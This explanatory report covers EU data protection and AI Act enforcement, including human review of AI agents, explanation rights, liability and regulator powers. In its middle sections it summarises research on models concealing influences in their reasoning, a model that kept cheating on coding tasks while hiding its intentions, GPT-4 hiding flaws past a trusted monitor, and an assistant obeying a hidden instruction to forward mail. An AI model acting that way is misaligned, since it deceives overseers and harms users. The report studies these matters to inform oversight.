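A reviewer who reads for seven hours a day can check 840 actions, or 42% of the total. If one action that day is harmful and the reviewer picks actions at random, they have a 42% chance of looking at it, and they may still miss the harm. When participants in Wolfe and colleagues (2005) searched images for a target, they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. With a 30% miss rate, the reviewer's chance of catching the harmful action falls to 29%, and the assistant may already have sent the email by then.

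It makes more sense to review certain actions before they happen. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Council's draft on language models recommends effective human review before an agent does anything with significant or irreversible effects. The reviewer must have real authority to pause, override or reverse the action. If 40 of the 2,000 actions involve sending, deleting or paying for something, checking them at three minutes each takes two hours.

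Someone still has to decide which actions are risky. In 2025, engineers at Meta proposed a rule of thumb that an agent working without human supervision should be able to do at most two of three things: handle input from untrusted sources, access sensitive data, and change things or communicate with the outside world. The email assistant can do all three. A firm could take away its ability to send mail, or have a person approve each message. The AEPD's guidance also includes a "Rule of 2" in its chapter on risk management.

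Companies increasingly use a second AI model to monitor the first. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a technical report from AISI, describes monitors that review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. If such a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, it produces about 20 false alarms a day. Checking them at five minutes each takes a person an hour and forty minutes instead of 16.7 hours, but that person now sees only what the monitor flags.

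### What an explanation must contain

A rejected applicant can hardly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged the customer not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment.

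The Court held that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The controller might instead tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it cannot simply refuse but must give the disputed information to the DPA or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

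The firm can give such an explanation without looking inside the model. Suppose the assistant ranks an applicant 850th out of 4,000, and only the top 200 make the shortlist. The firm removes a three-year career gap from the application, changes nothing else and runs the ranking again. If the applicant now comes 190th, the gap kept them off the shortlist, and they can explain that they were caring for a parent. The firm should repeat the test several times, because a language model may not give the same ranking twice.

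A firm could misuse this method by reporting a harmless factor and omitting another, such as age, that mattered just as much. A DPA that doubts an explanation should therefore choose its own variations and have the firm run them.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on the system's output, and it covers most systems on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment tools. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also applies when a human makes the final decision. It will have practical effect once the rules for those systems apply at the end of 2027.

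### What interpretability research can deliver

The test with the career gap shows that the gap mattered, but not how the model used it. Interpretability researchers try to find this out by studying the model's internal calculations. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to arrive at Austin. When they replaced this representation with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used this step.

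Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and analysing even a short prompt could take hours. At two hours per application, explaining the ranking of 4,000 applicants would take 8,000 hours. The method is better suited to investigating a serious incident than to answering everyone who asks for reasons.

Probes are much faster. A probe is a simple program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect deception by a model from Meta. When set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught at least 95% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The researchers still did not consider this reliable enough as a defence. Probes are useful for monitoring an agent, but they are of little help to a rejected applicant because their alarms come without reasons.

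### Can people trust a model's written reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. If a firm forwards this text to an applicant as an explanation, it may omit factors that influenced the answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by asking models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

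An assistant might likewise write that an applicant lacks experience when the applicant's age was the deciding factor. The Court of Justice requires a controller to explain the principles it actually applied, so a firm should not pass on the assistant's written reasoning as an explanation without checking it, for instance by changing the age and running the ranking again.

A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning detected far more cheating on programming tasks than one with access only to its actions. But when they trained the model not to write down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating and hid its intentions.

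Models' written reasoning is becoming a weaker source of evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Some of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than AISI expected, and other methods cannot yet fully replace written reasoning.

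An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the trend will continue. It found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, and a model that can hide its reasoning on request may not do so in everyday use. Still, a company that relies on written reasoning to supervise its agents should check with each new model that this still works.

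### Who is responsible when an agent acts

Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability. Data protection law reduces this problem because responsibility under the GDPR does not depend on knowing why an agent did something. The AEPD describes agents as a means of processing personal data, so the organisation that decides to use one remains the controller.

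The Council of Europe's draft guidelines take the same position. The Council, which is separate from the EU, administers Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. According to Rijo, the version of 26 August 2026 states that calling a system an agent does not change the roles of controllers and processors. It also recommends that controllers keep an inventory of an agent's tools and data flows, and give it only credentials that they can quickly revoke. The guidelines interpret the modernised convention and create no new obligations. The responsible committee planned to adopt them at its plenary, scheduled for 18 to 20 November according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026). It is unclear whether it did, so the text should be treated as a draft until the Council confirms its adoption.

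Suppose a customer writes to a firm, and the firm's AI assistant reads the message, sends it to an outside translation service and enters a meeting in an online calendar. The customer never agreed to this, but the firm may be able to rely on legitimate interest instead of consent. It must still tell customers what happens to their messages. The AEPD also expects the controller to document these data flows and identify each third party's role, as Mondaq's *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* explains.

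| What happens to the message | Who is responsible under the GDPR | Roles under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's assistant reads and answers it | The firm as controller; the assistant's maker as processor | The firm is the deployer, the maker the provider |
| The maker trains a model on it for its own purposes | The maker as controller; the firm for letting the maker use it | The maker is the provider |
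| A private user's assistant reads it | The maker, because the GDPR exempts the user | The maker is the provider; the user is not a deployer |
| The assistant obeys a hidden instruction and forwards it to a stranger | The firm as controller; the maker too if it neglected its security duties | The firm is the deployer, the maker the provider |

In the last case, the firm might object that it never told the assistant to forward anything. But in a 2024 case against the German legal publisher juris, the Court of Justice held that a controller cannot avoid paying compensation merely by showing that an employee disobeyed its instructions. This excuse should be even weaker for software that the firm chose and gave access to its mailbox.

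Under Article 82 of the GDPR, the customer also doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. If several controllers or processors are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable for the full amount and can then recover a share from the others. The customer still has to prove an infringement, actual damage and a link between the two. It can also be hard to find out who was involved. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (May 2026), an earlier version of the Convention 108 guidelines, lists identifying the accountable companies in such a chain as a persistent challenge.

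The AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer but gives the customer no claim to compensation, only the right to complain to a market surveillance authority. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI and then withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people can claim without proving that the manufacturer was at fault, but only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. They cannot claim under it for an unfair rejection or an intrusion into their correspondence.

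### Legal remedies and tests of oversight

AI regulators could therefore take from data protection law the idea that people harmed by an AI system have a claim of their own. If an agent breaks into someone's computer during a test, the owner should be able to demand an account of what the agent did and compensation for repairs, even if the computer contained no personal data. At present, the owner mostly depends on general liability law and an authority's willingness to act.

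DPAs could in turn test whether oversight works, as safety researchers do. In 2023 Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research had GPT-4 hide flaws in computer programs, then measured how many of the flawed programs got past a weaker but trusted model that could send suspicious ones for closer inspection. Airports test their staff similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of harmless luggage.

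The personnel manager's firm could do the same by adding 60 strong invented applications to the 4,000, giving them falsely low rankings and including them in the sample of low-ranked applications that a person reads. If the reviewer catches only 12 of them, the measured catch rate is 20%, and the true rate is probably between 12% and 32%. The firm could then no longer list human review as an effective safeguard in its DPIA. Sixty applications are too few to distinguish a good reviewer from a slightly better one, but enough to identify a reviewer who approves almost everything. A DPA could ask for this figure whenever a company claims that Article 22 does not apply because a human makes the decision.

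## Independence, powers and resources of the institutions

A DPA that asks a company how many mistakes its reviewers catch needs the power to compel an answer and staff who can judge whether the figure is credible. It must also be free to act on the answer even if the government would rather it didn't. No institution in this field has all the powers, staff and independence it needs. DPAs have the best legal protection against interference. The AI Office has wide powers over AI models but few staff to use them. The UK's AI Security Institute has many engineers but cannot sanction anyone.

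### Who can give them orders

An authority is independent in law if nobody outside it can tell it how to decide a case or dismiss its head over a decision. Article 52 of the GDPR requires DPAs to act with "complete independence". Their members may not take instructions, and each authority chooses its own staff and has a separate public budget. A government can dismiss a member only for serious misconduct or if the member no longer meets the conditions for the job.

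The Court of Justice enforced this standard strictly even before the GDPR. In 2010 it ruled against Germany for letting state governments supervise DPAs, because the mere risk of political influence was enough to breach it. In 2014 it ruled against Hungary for cutting short its data protection commissioner's term by replacing the office with a new authority.

Independence also depends on money and on where staff have worked before. In 2025 Ireland appointed Niamh Sweeney, who had held public policy jobs at Facebook and WhatsApp, as one of its three data protection commissioners. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the privacy organisation noyb objected to a former lobbyist supervising large technology companies. Having worked for such a company does not prove bias, and a regulator benefits from people who know the industry. But Ireland's authority supervises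 so many of these companies that it has more to lose than most if the public doubts its impartiality.

The AI Act requires national authorities to work independently and without bias, but gives the AI Office no comparable status. The Office is part of the Commission, whose members must be independent of national governments but make political choices themselves. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page, the Office also promotes AI, and only two of its six units deal mainly with regulation and safety. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a *New York Times* report that the commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, given the possible economic and geopolitical harm. Weighing such harm is part of the Commission's job, but a DPA that held back a case because of it would be neglecting its duty.

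Ministers can change the mission of an AI safety institute with an announcement. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Safety teams inside companies depend on the managers whose plans they question. In 2023 OpenAI promised a team working on the control of future AI systems a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. *Fortune* reported a year later, citing unnamed sources, that the team, which OpenAI had since dissolved, never received it.

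A data protection officer is better protected. Under Article 38 of the GDPR, the company may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it, and the officer reports directly to top management. The officer cannot stop a product but can call it unlawful without being dismissed for it. AI regulators could require the same protection for whoever signs a model's safety assessment. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, but it helps only those who have already decided to go outside the company.

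### What they can demand and forbid

| | DPA | AI Office (general-purpose models) | AI safety institute | Company safety team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it can inspect | Data, documents and premises | Documents and models, including source code | What companies agree to show | What management allows |
| What it can stop | The processing of personal data | The supply of a model in the EU | Usually nothing | Only what management lets it stop |
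| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | None | None |
| Complaints from the public | Must handle them | Accepts them, but has no comparable duty | No formal role | No formal role |
| Staff | Almost 300 in France and about 250 in Ireland in 2024 | More than 140, about 40 of them in the AI safety unit | About 250 in the UK in 2025 | Varies by company |

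*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office's powers as a sequence. The Office can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, evaluate the model under Article 92, and require changes or withdraw the model from the market under Article 93. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover, including for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1% for those offences. Because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the Commission can also act against the service under the Digital Services Act, which allows fines of up to 6% of turnover.

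In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with companies its first tool of choice. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a company offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding.

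AI safety institutes depend on developers' goodwill. The British institute could not have delayed the release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and according to *Time* magazine, Google gave it access in 2025 only after releasing the model.

Unlike the other institutions, DPAs must respond to individual complaints, and a person who gets no response within three months can take the DPA to court. Italy's DPA, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, reports in its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026) that it responded to 4,288 complaints and 145,846 other reports from the public in 2025. Assuming 250 working days in a year, that is 17 complaints and 583 reports a day. It carried out 130 inspections that year. The duty to respond protects people whom a regulator might otherwise ignore, but it leaves an authority little time for dangers that nobody has complained about yet.

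### How many people enforce the AI Act?

Reports of the AI Office's staff numbers vary widely, partly because they count different groups. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, as telling the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit. The two smaller figures probably describe the same unit, counted at different times or by different rules. The *New York Times* also reported about 40 staff in the unit in September.

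Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people across that unit and the regulation and compliance unit. That leaves about half the Office for other work, such as supporting research and the use of AI in health care. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that 38 more people would begin monitoring companies. These may be the same jobs as the roughly 40 new posts that Politis expects to open during 2027, in which case most would still be vacant.

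The British institute has long been larger than the AI Office. It had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can also pay more than the usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality, whereas the AI Office must hire EU citizens on rigid pay scales. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

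Large DPAs have more staff than the AI Office, but few of them can test an AI model. The French authority, the CNIL, created an AI department in 2023 with five people. It later built its PANAME testing library with outside partners, so a DPA does not have to employ every expert it needs.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. On 11 April it suspended the ban and set conditions, including a proper privacy policy (Chiara, 2025). Within weeks, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and introduced an age check.

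In its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis and had informed people poorly. It also found that OpenAI had failed to check users' ages, notify the Garante of the breach, or carry out an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue for the period.

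The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without examining whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. It ruled only on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, which concerned the GDPR's one-stop-shop. Under this mechanism, the DPA of the country where a company has its main or only EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national DPA could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its establishment on 15 February 2024, almost nine months before the fine.

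The Garante had referred the violations it considered ongoing to Ireland and kept those it considered finished. The court rejected this distinction. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion that a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up an establishment before the final decision. The court inferred that this rule also covers finished violations because the opinion says the question concerns "mainly" continuing ones. Other DPAs had already transferred their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

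In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the alleged violations. But in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), Christakis and Monga doubt that it can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. Their doubt is most convincing for the breach notification, because the 72-hour deadline ran out on 23 March 2023, the day before OpenAI founded its Irish company. The Irish authority has a much clearer claim to act on the training of models, which continued after that date.

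If higher courts adopt the Roman judge's reasoning, a company could launch a chatbot without an EU office, wait until several DPAs are close to a decision, and then open a subsidiary. Those DPAs would have to transfer their pending cases, and some of the conduct might go unpunished. A single judge issued the ruling at first instance, and the Garante can appeal to Italy's supreme court. No appeal was publicly known by early December 2026. Christakis and Monga would like the EU Court of Justice to settle the question, which would also protect companies from contradictory national rulings.

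### Replika, DeepSeek and Grok

The Garante has also acted against other chatbots. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American maker of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million for lacking a legal basis and an effective age check, two years after first restricting the service. In January 2025 it restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. That restriction was still in force in March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded from the Italian market. About a dozen European DPAs are investigating the service in parallel. Because DeepSeek has no EU establishment, no lead authority can take over these cases, and no DPA can decide for the others.

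In August 2024 the Irish data protection authority used emergency powers to ask the High Court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. It was the first time any lead authority had used these powers over AI. X agreed to suspend the processing permanently, but the authority still opened a formal inquiry in April 2025 into the use of public posts to train Grok.

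Two months before the X case, the Irish authority had persuaded Meta to pause its plans to train models on adults' public posts. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, technical safeguards and an easier way to object. Whether the authority's intervention succeeded depends on what it is compared with. Critics who think the training is unlawful see only a delay of nearly a year, but the changes gave people who wanted to object a better chance to do so.

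The Cross-Border Data Forum uses these cases to defend the DPAs' record, arguing that OpenAI and others would not have made such changes voluntarily. The timing supports this in Italy, where OpenAI made its changes within weeks of the ban. It is harder to show that DPA pressure made AI companies open European offices, since they also wanted customers there. The Forum concedes that informal pressure creates no precedent. For example, a company launching a chatbot today has no final court ruling to consult on whether OpenAI's original training was lawful.

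### Fines that nobody has paid

The GDPR's wider enforcement record is also mixed. A 2024 Commission report found that DPAs together receive over 100,000 complaints a year and had imposed more than 6,680 fines, worth about €4.2 billion. Typical handling times for complaints ranged from one to twelve months, depending on the country. PPC Land reports that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This figure alone does not prove that DPAs are lenient, because many complaints are unfounded and others end when the company corrects its mistake.

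The collection of fines is a better reason for concern. According to PPC Land, courts have annulled or companies are contesting almost 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced since 2018. Noyb calculates that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines against large companies. Those fines exceed €4 billion, so Ireland has collected roughly €24 million, less than the €37 million that the Garante collected in 2025 alone. The main reason is that companies that appeal in Ireland do not have to pay until the courts decide.

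Ireland is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies, so it investigates them and drafts the decisions. If other DPAs object and the authorities cannot agree, the EDPB decides. Ireland proposed a fine of at most €50 million over WhatsApp's privacy notices, but imposed €225 million after the EDPB intervened. Noyb filed complaints against Meta's services on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. More than six years later, in January 2025, the EU's General Court held that the EDPB could make Ireland investigate those complaints further.

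A regulation adopted in November 2025 is meant to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, or 12 in simpler cases, with a possible extension of up to 12 months in complex ones. PPC Land had criticised the proposal for creating about ten types of procedure. The deadlines for DPAs also do not apply to the courts, where OpenAI's appeal took more than a year.

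### What AI regulators can learn from this

The AI Act avoids part of the problem because the Commission itself supervises and fines the providers of general-purpose models, so a company cannot choose a friendlier regulator by opening an office in another country. But if the Commission hesitates for political reasons, no national authority can use those powers in its place. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Italy could restrict ChatGPT in 2023 while other DPAs were still considering what to do. Giving the AI Office a legal guarantee of independence would reduce the risk of political hesitation while keeping a single regulator.

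The AI Office should also learn from the €746 million fine that Luxembourg's DPA imposed on Amazon. In March 2026, a court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the GDPR, but annulled the fine because the DPA had not properly examined whether Amazon was at fault. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines only for intentional or negligent violations, so the Office will have to establish what a company knew about its model, and when. To do this, it needs access to internal messages and test results, and enough staff to read them.

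Temporary orders may matter more than fines when products change every few months. The Italian ban led to changes within weeks, whereas the fine took 19 months and no longer stands. Temporary orders need a procedure for correcting mistakes quickly, because suspending a harmless service hurts its users.

### Can safety techniques protect companies from regulation?

Companies can also influence regulators through the technology they build. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, distinguish between avoiding existing law and shaping future law. Privacy techniques can help with the first, because a company that encrypts data, trains a model on users' own devices or replaces real records with synthetic ones can argue that it does not process personal data. In 2018, Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertising with purchases in shops. Neither company had to reveal its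 customers' identities to the other, but Google still learned more about which advertisements worked.

Safety techniques can help shape future law. According to Yew and Judge, companies present tests of dangerous capabilities as rigorous enough to justify voluntary commitments but too new for legislators to turn into binding rules. OpenAI stressed in 2023 that such evaluations were "nascent". In 2024, when California was considering a safety bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the same reason for not legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge add that the British institute often does not publish its test results. A government body can therefore make a voluntary system look trustworthy without giving the public a way to check it.

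Yew and Judge do not claim that these techniques fail to protect people. Their evidence is largely what companies told legislators and the public, so it shows how companies used the arguments but not how often the arguments succeeded. The record in the EU is mixed. Google asked for an exemption for open-source software, and the AI Act includes a limited one. Google also argued that privacy techniques would make it impossible to give authorities direct access to some data sets, but the Act does not expressly exempt companies that use those techniques. Capability evaluations, which began as voluntary, are now legally required for the most capable models.

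In 2018 the Court of Justice held that an organisation can share responsibility as a controller without having access to the data. A company that trains its model on users' phones therefore cannot avoid responsibility under the GDPR just by leaving the data there.

Regulators still need the companies' knowledge. Researchers at Google helped develop the canary test for memorisation, which gives DPAs evidence they can use against developers, including Google. An AI Office with about 40 safety staff could not repeat every test a large developer runs. Yew and Judge themselves want regulators to have technical experts who can assess what companies tell them.

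A regulator can accept this help without letting companies decide what counts as proof. It could choose some of the tests itself, repeat a sample of the company's tests, and publish the results unless they would help an attacker. If a company refuses access, the regulator should treat the missing evidence as a reason for more caution. An authority that can demand access can do this more easily than an institute that needs the company's permission to test its next model.

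### Authorities that do both jobs

Some data protection authorities (DPAs) also supervise AI. For certain high-risk uses by police, border authorities and courts, Article 74(8) of the AI Act requires member states to appoint either a DPA or another authority that meets similar conditions of independence. For most other uses, member states can freely choose which authority to appoint. In its 2025 AI law, Italy gave the main roles to its agencies for digital administration and cybersecurity rather than to its DPA, the Garante. Both agencies are closer to the government than the Garante is.

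The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) enforces both data protection law and the AI Act within the EU's own institutions. If the Commission uses AI to rank job applications, the EDPS can examine the applicants' data and the ranking system together. It can fine an institution up to €1.5 million for using a banned AI system. It has shown that it will act against the Commission. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules and ordered changes. It closed the case in 2025, after the Commission had complied.

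Since January 2023, a department of the Dutch DPA has coordinated the supervision of algorithms. The government created it after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a risk model that took nationality into account. The department looks for risks across sectors, helps regulators agree on how to interpret the rules, and publishes regular reports on AI risks. It received no new powers to impose penalties. Its planned budget was €1 million for 2023, rising to €3.6 million by 2026, still a small fraction of what the British institute started with.

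Singapore has gone further in combining the roles, but its regulator is less independent. The Personal Data Protection Commission is part of the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body that also promotes the digital industry. The Authority enforces the data protection law, launched the AI Verify testing tools in 2022 and published a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. Its engineers and privacy lawyers can work on one product without negotiating between agencies. But the data protection law does not apply to public agencies, so the regulator cannot use it against the government in the way the EDPS used EU law against the European Commission.

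## Cooperation between data protection and AI authorities

European countries usually have one authority to enforce the GDPR and another to enforce the AI Act, and a single product can involve several of each. Suppose that in 2028, when the AI Act's requirements for AI hiring systems apply, a Spanish company sells software that ranks job applicants. The software runs on a general-purpose model from an American developer with its European headquarters in Ireland. A German employer uses the software on 4,000 applicants, and a rejected applicant complains.

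### Six authorities and one ranking

| Authority | What it supervises | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The developer's model | Documentation, access to the model, changes to it |
| German market surveillance authority | The ranking software and the employer's use of it | Documentation, training data, sometimes source code; corrections or withdrawal |
| German DPA | The employer's processing of applications | The DPIA, access to data and premises, an end to the processing |
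| Spanish DPA | The software company, if it uses applications for its own purposes | The same powers as the German DPA |
| Irish DPA | The developer's use of personal data in training | The same powers, including orders to erase data |
| Equality body | Equal treatment in recruitment | AI Act documentation that it needs for its work |

If the software company belonged to the developer's group, the AI Office might supervise the ranking software too. But CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists certain high-risk uses from Annex III among the exceptions to the Office's exclusive competence, so the group would have to check whether recruitment is one of them. The employer would remain under national supervision either way, because the Office's competence extends only to deployers in the provider's own group, according to the European Union's recitals to the Omnibus.

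Two authorities can look at the same facts and reach different conclusions. The market surveillance authority may correctly find that the software lets staff override the ranking, as the AI Act requires, while the DPA correctly finds that staff almost never do so, which makes the ranking an automated decision under the GDPR. Similarly, the AI Office may be satisfied with the model's safety while the Irish DPA finds that the developer trained it unlawfully and orders it erased. The software company would then have to replace the model.

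Incompatible orders should be rarer. The AI Act requires the employer to keep the software's logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. If the DPA orders earlier deletion, the employer can comply with both laws, but the market surveillance authority may lose the evidence it needs to investigate the complaint.

The AI Act's clause leaving the GDPR unaffected does not settle such cases. Wünschelbaum points out in *Without Prejudice to What?* that clauses of this kind prevent the later and more specific law from prevailing, as it usually would, but do not specify how both laws can apply to the same processing.

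### What *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* requires

In July 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about authorities with overlapping powers. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had prohibited Facebook from combining its users' data with data from other services and websites without their consent. It considered the practice an abuse of market power, partly because it broke the GDPR. Meta argued that only a DPA could decide whether the practice broke the GDPR.

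The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR if its own case requires it. But the EU Treaty obliges authorities to cooperate sincerely, so the competition authority must proceed as follows.

1. It checks whether a DPA or a court has already decided on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that decision on the GDPR, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
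2. It consults the DPA if it is unsure what an earlier decision covers, if the DPA is examining the same conduct, or if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach.
3. It gives the DPA a reasonable time to answer. If the DPA has no objection or does not reply, it may continue.

The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish DPAs, and they had not objected.

An AI authority that doubts a provider's declaration of compliance with data protection law has to interpret the GDPR to check it. A DPA may also need to interpret the AI Act. Wünschelbaum notes that judging whether an interest is "legitimate" under the GDPR requires considering the other laws that apply, so an employer that uses a banned AI system could hardly rely on legitimate interest.

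The EDPB's *Template for Cross-Regulatory Cooperation Agreements* (2026) turns the judgment into clauses that a DPA and any other regulator can sign. Under the July 2026 draft, neither authority may depart from the other's decision on the law the other enforces, but each can still draw its own conclusions under its own law. The draft also provides for training, staff exchanges and joint investigations, although each authority still adopts its own decision. The EDPB published the final version, which is optional, on 2 December after consulting other regulators for twelve weeks.

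The judgment leaves several questions open for AI. It protects earlier decisions, but most of the Irish DPA's work on AI products ends in recommendations, which another authority is probably free to disregard. The judgment also applies to "similar" conduct, and it is hard to say whether a decision about one version of a model covers the next, trained on different data. The Court also did not define a reasonable time. Six months may be reasonable for a social network's terms of use, but an AI developer may have replaced the model by then.

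### When a company can be fined twice

Article 50 of the EU Charter prohibits trying or punishing anyone twice for the same offence, a rule known as *ne bis in idem*. The rule also covers administrative fines that are severe and meant to punish, which almost certainly includes the largest fines under the GDPR and the AI Act. An offence counts as the same if the facts are the same, even if the two laws describe it differently.

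Suppose the software company trained its system on 50,000 old applications, mostly from men, that it had no right to use. The Spanish DPA could fine it for unlawful processing, and a market surveillance authority could fine it for poor training data. If the company's worldwide turnover were €1 billion, the maximum fines would be €40 million and €30 million. The company would argue that both authorities are punishing it for using the same applications.

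In many cases the rule would not help the company. The employer can be fined even if the software company has already paid a fine, since they are different legal persons. Violations based on separate facts, such as keeping applications too long and failing to write technical documentation, can each be punished. The rule normally does not prevent an order to delete data or repair a system, because such an order is normally not a punishment. It takes effect only when one of the decisions becomes final, whether that decision is a fine or an acquittal.

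Under certain conditions, the Court allows a second penalty even for the same facts. In *bpost* (2022), Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company €2.3 million in 2011 over its discounts, and the competition authority had fined it €37.4 million in 2012 over the same discounts. A court annulled the first fine in 2016, and the company argued that this final decision ruled out the second. The Court held that the second fine could be lawful if the two laws pursued different, complementary aims and clear rules let the company foresee both proceedings and their coordination. The authorities also had to coordinate in practice, act close together in time and keep the total penalty proportionate.

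The GDPR and the AI Act meet some of these conditions. Their aims differ, and a company can foresee that both laws may apply because Article 99 of the AI Act requires authorities to take account of fines under other laws for the same conduct. The recitals to the European Union's Omnibus require authorities enforcing the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) to coordinate so that the total penalty is proportionate. No equally detailed rules exist for the AI Act and the GDPR.

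Poor coordination between authorities can therefore invalidate a fine. In 2023 the Court applied *ne bis in idem* to Volkswagen, which Italy had fined €5 million and Germany €1 billion over manipulated diesel engines. Italy had imposed its fine about two years before Germany, but the German decision became final first and the two authorities had not coordinated, so the Italian fine could not stand.

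### The guidelines that have not appeared

The Commission and the EDPB have been working on joint guidelines on the AI Act and the GDPR for at least a year. The conference slides *AI Act and GDPR Interplay* trace the project back to December 2024, when the EDPB called for clarity about how the two laws interact, including in enforcement. Around the same time, representatives of the AI Office attended an EDPB meeting to discuss working together, according to Mondaq's *EDPB calls for alignment between GDPR and EU digital legislation*.

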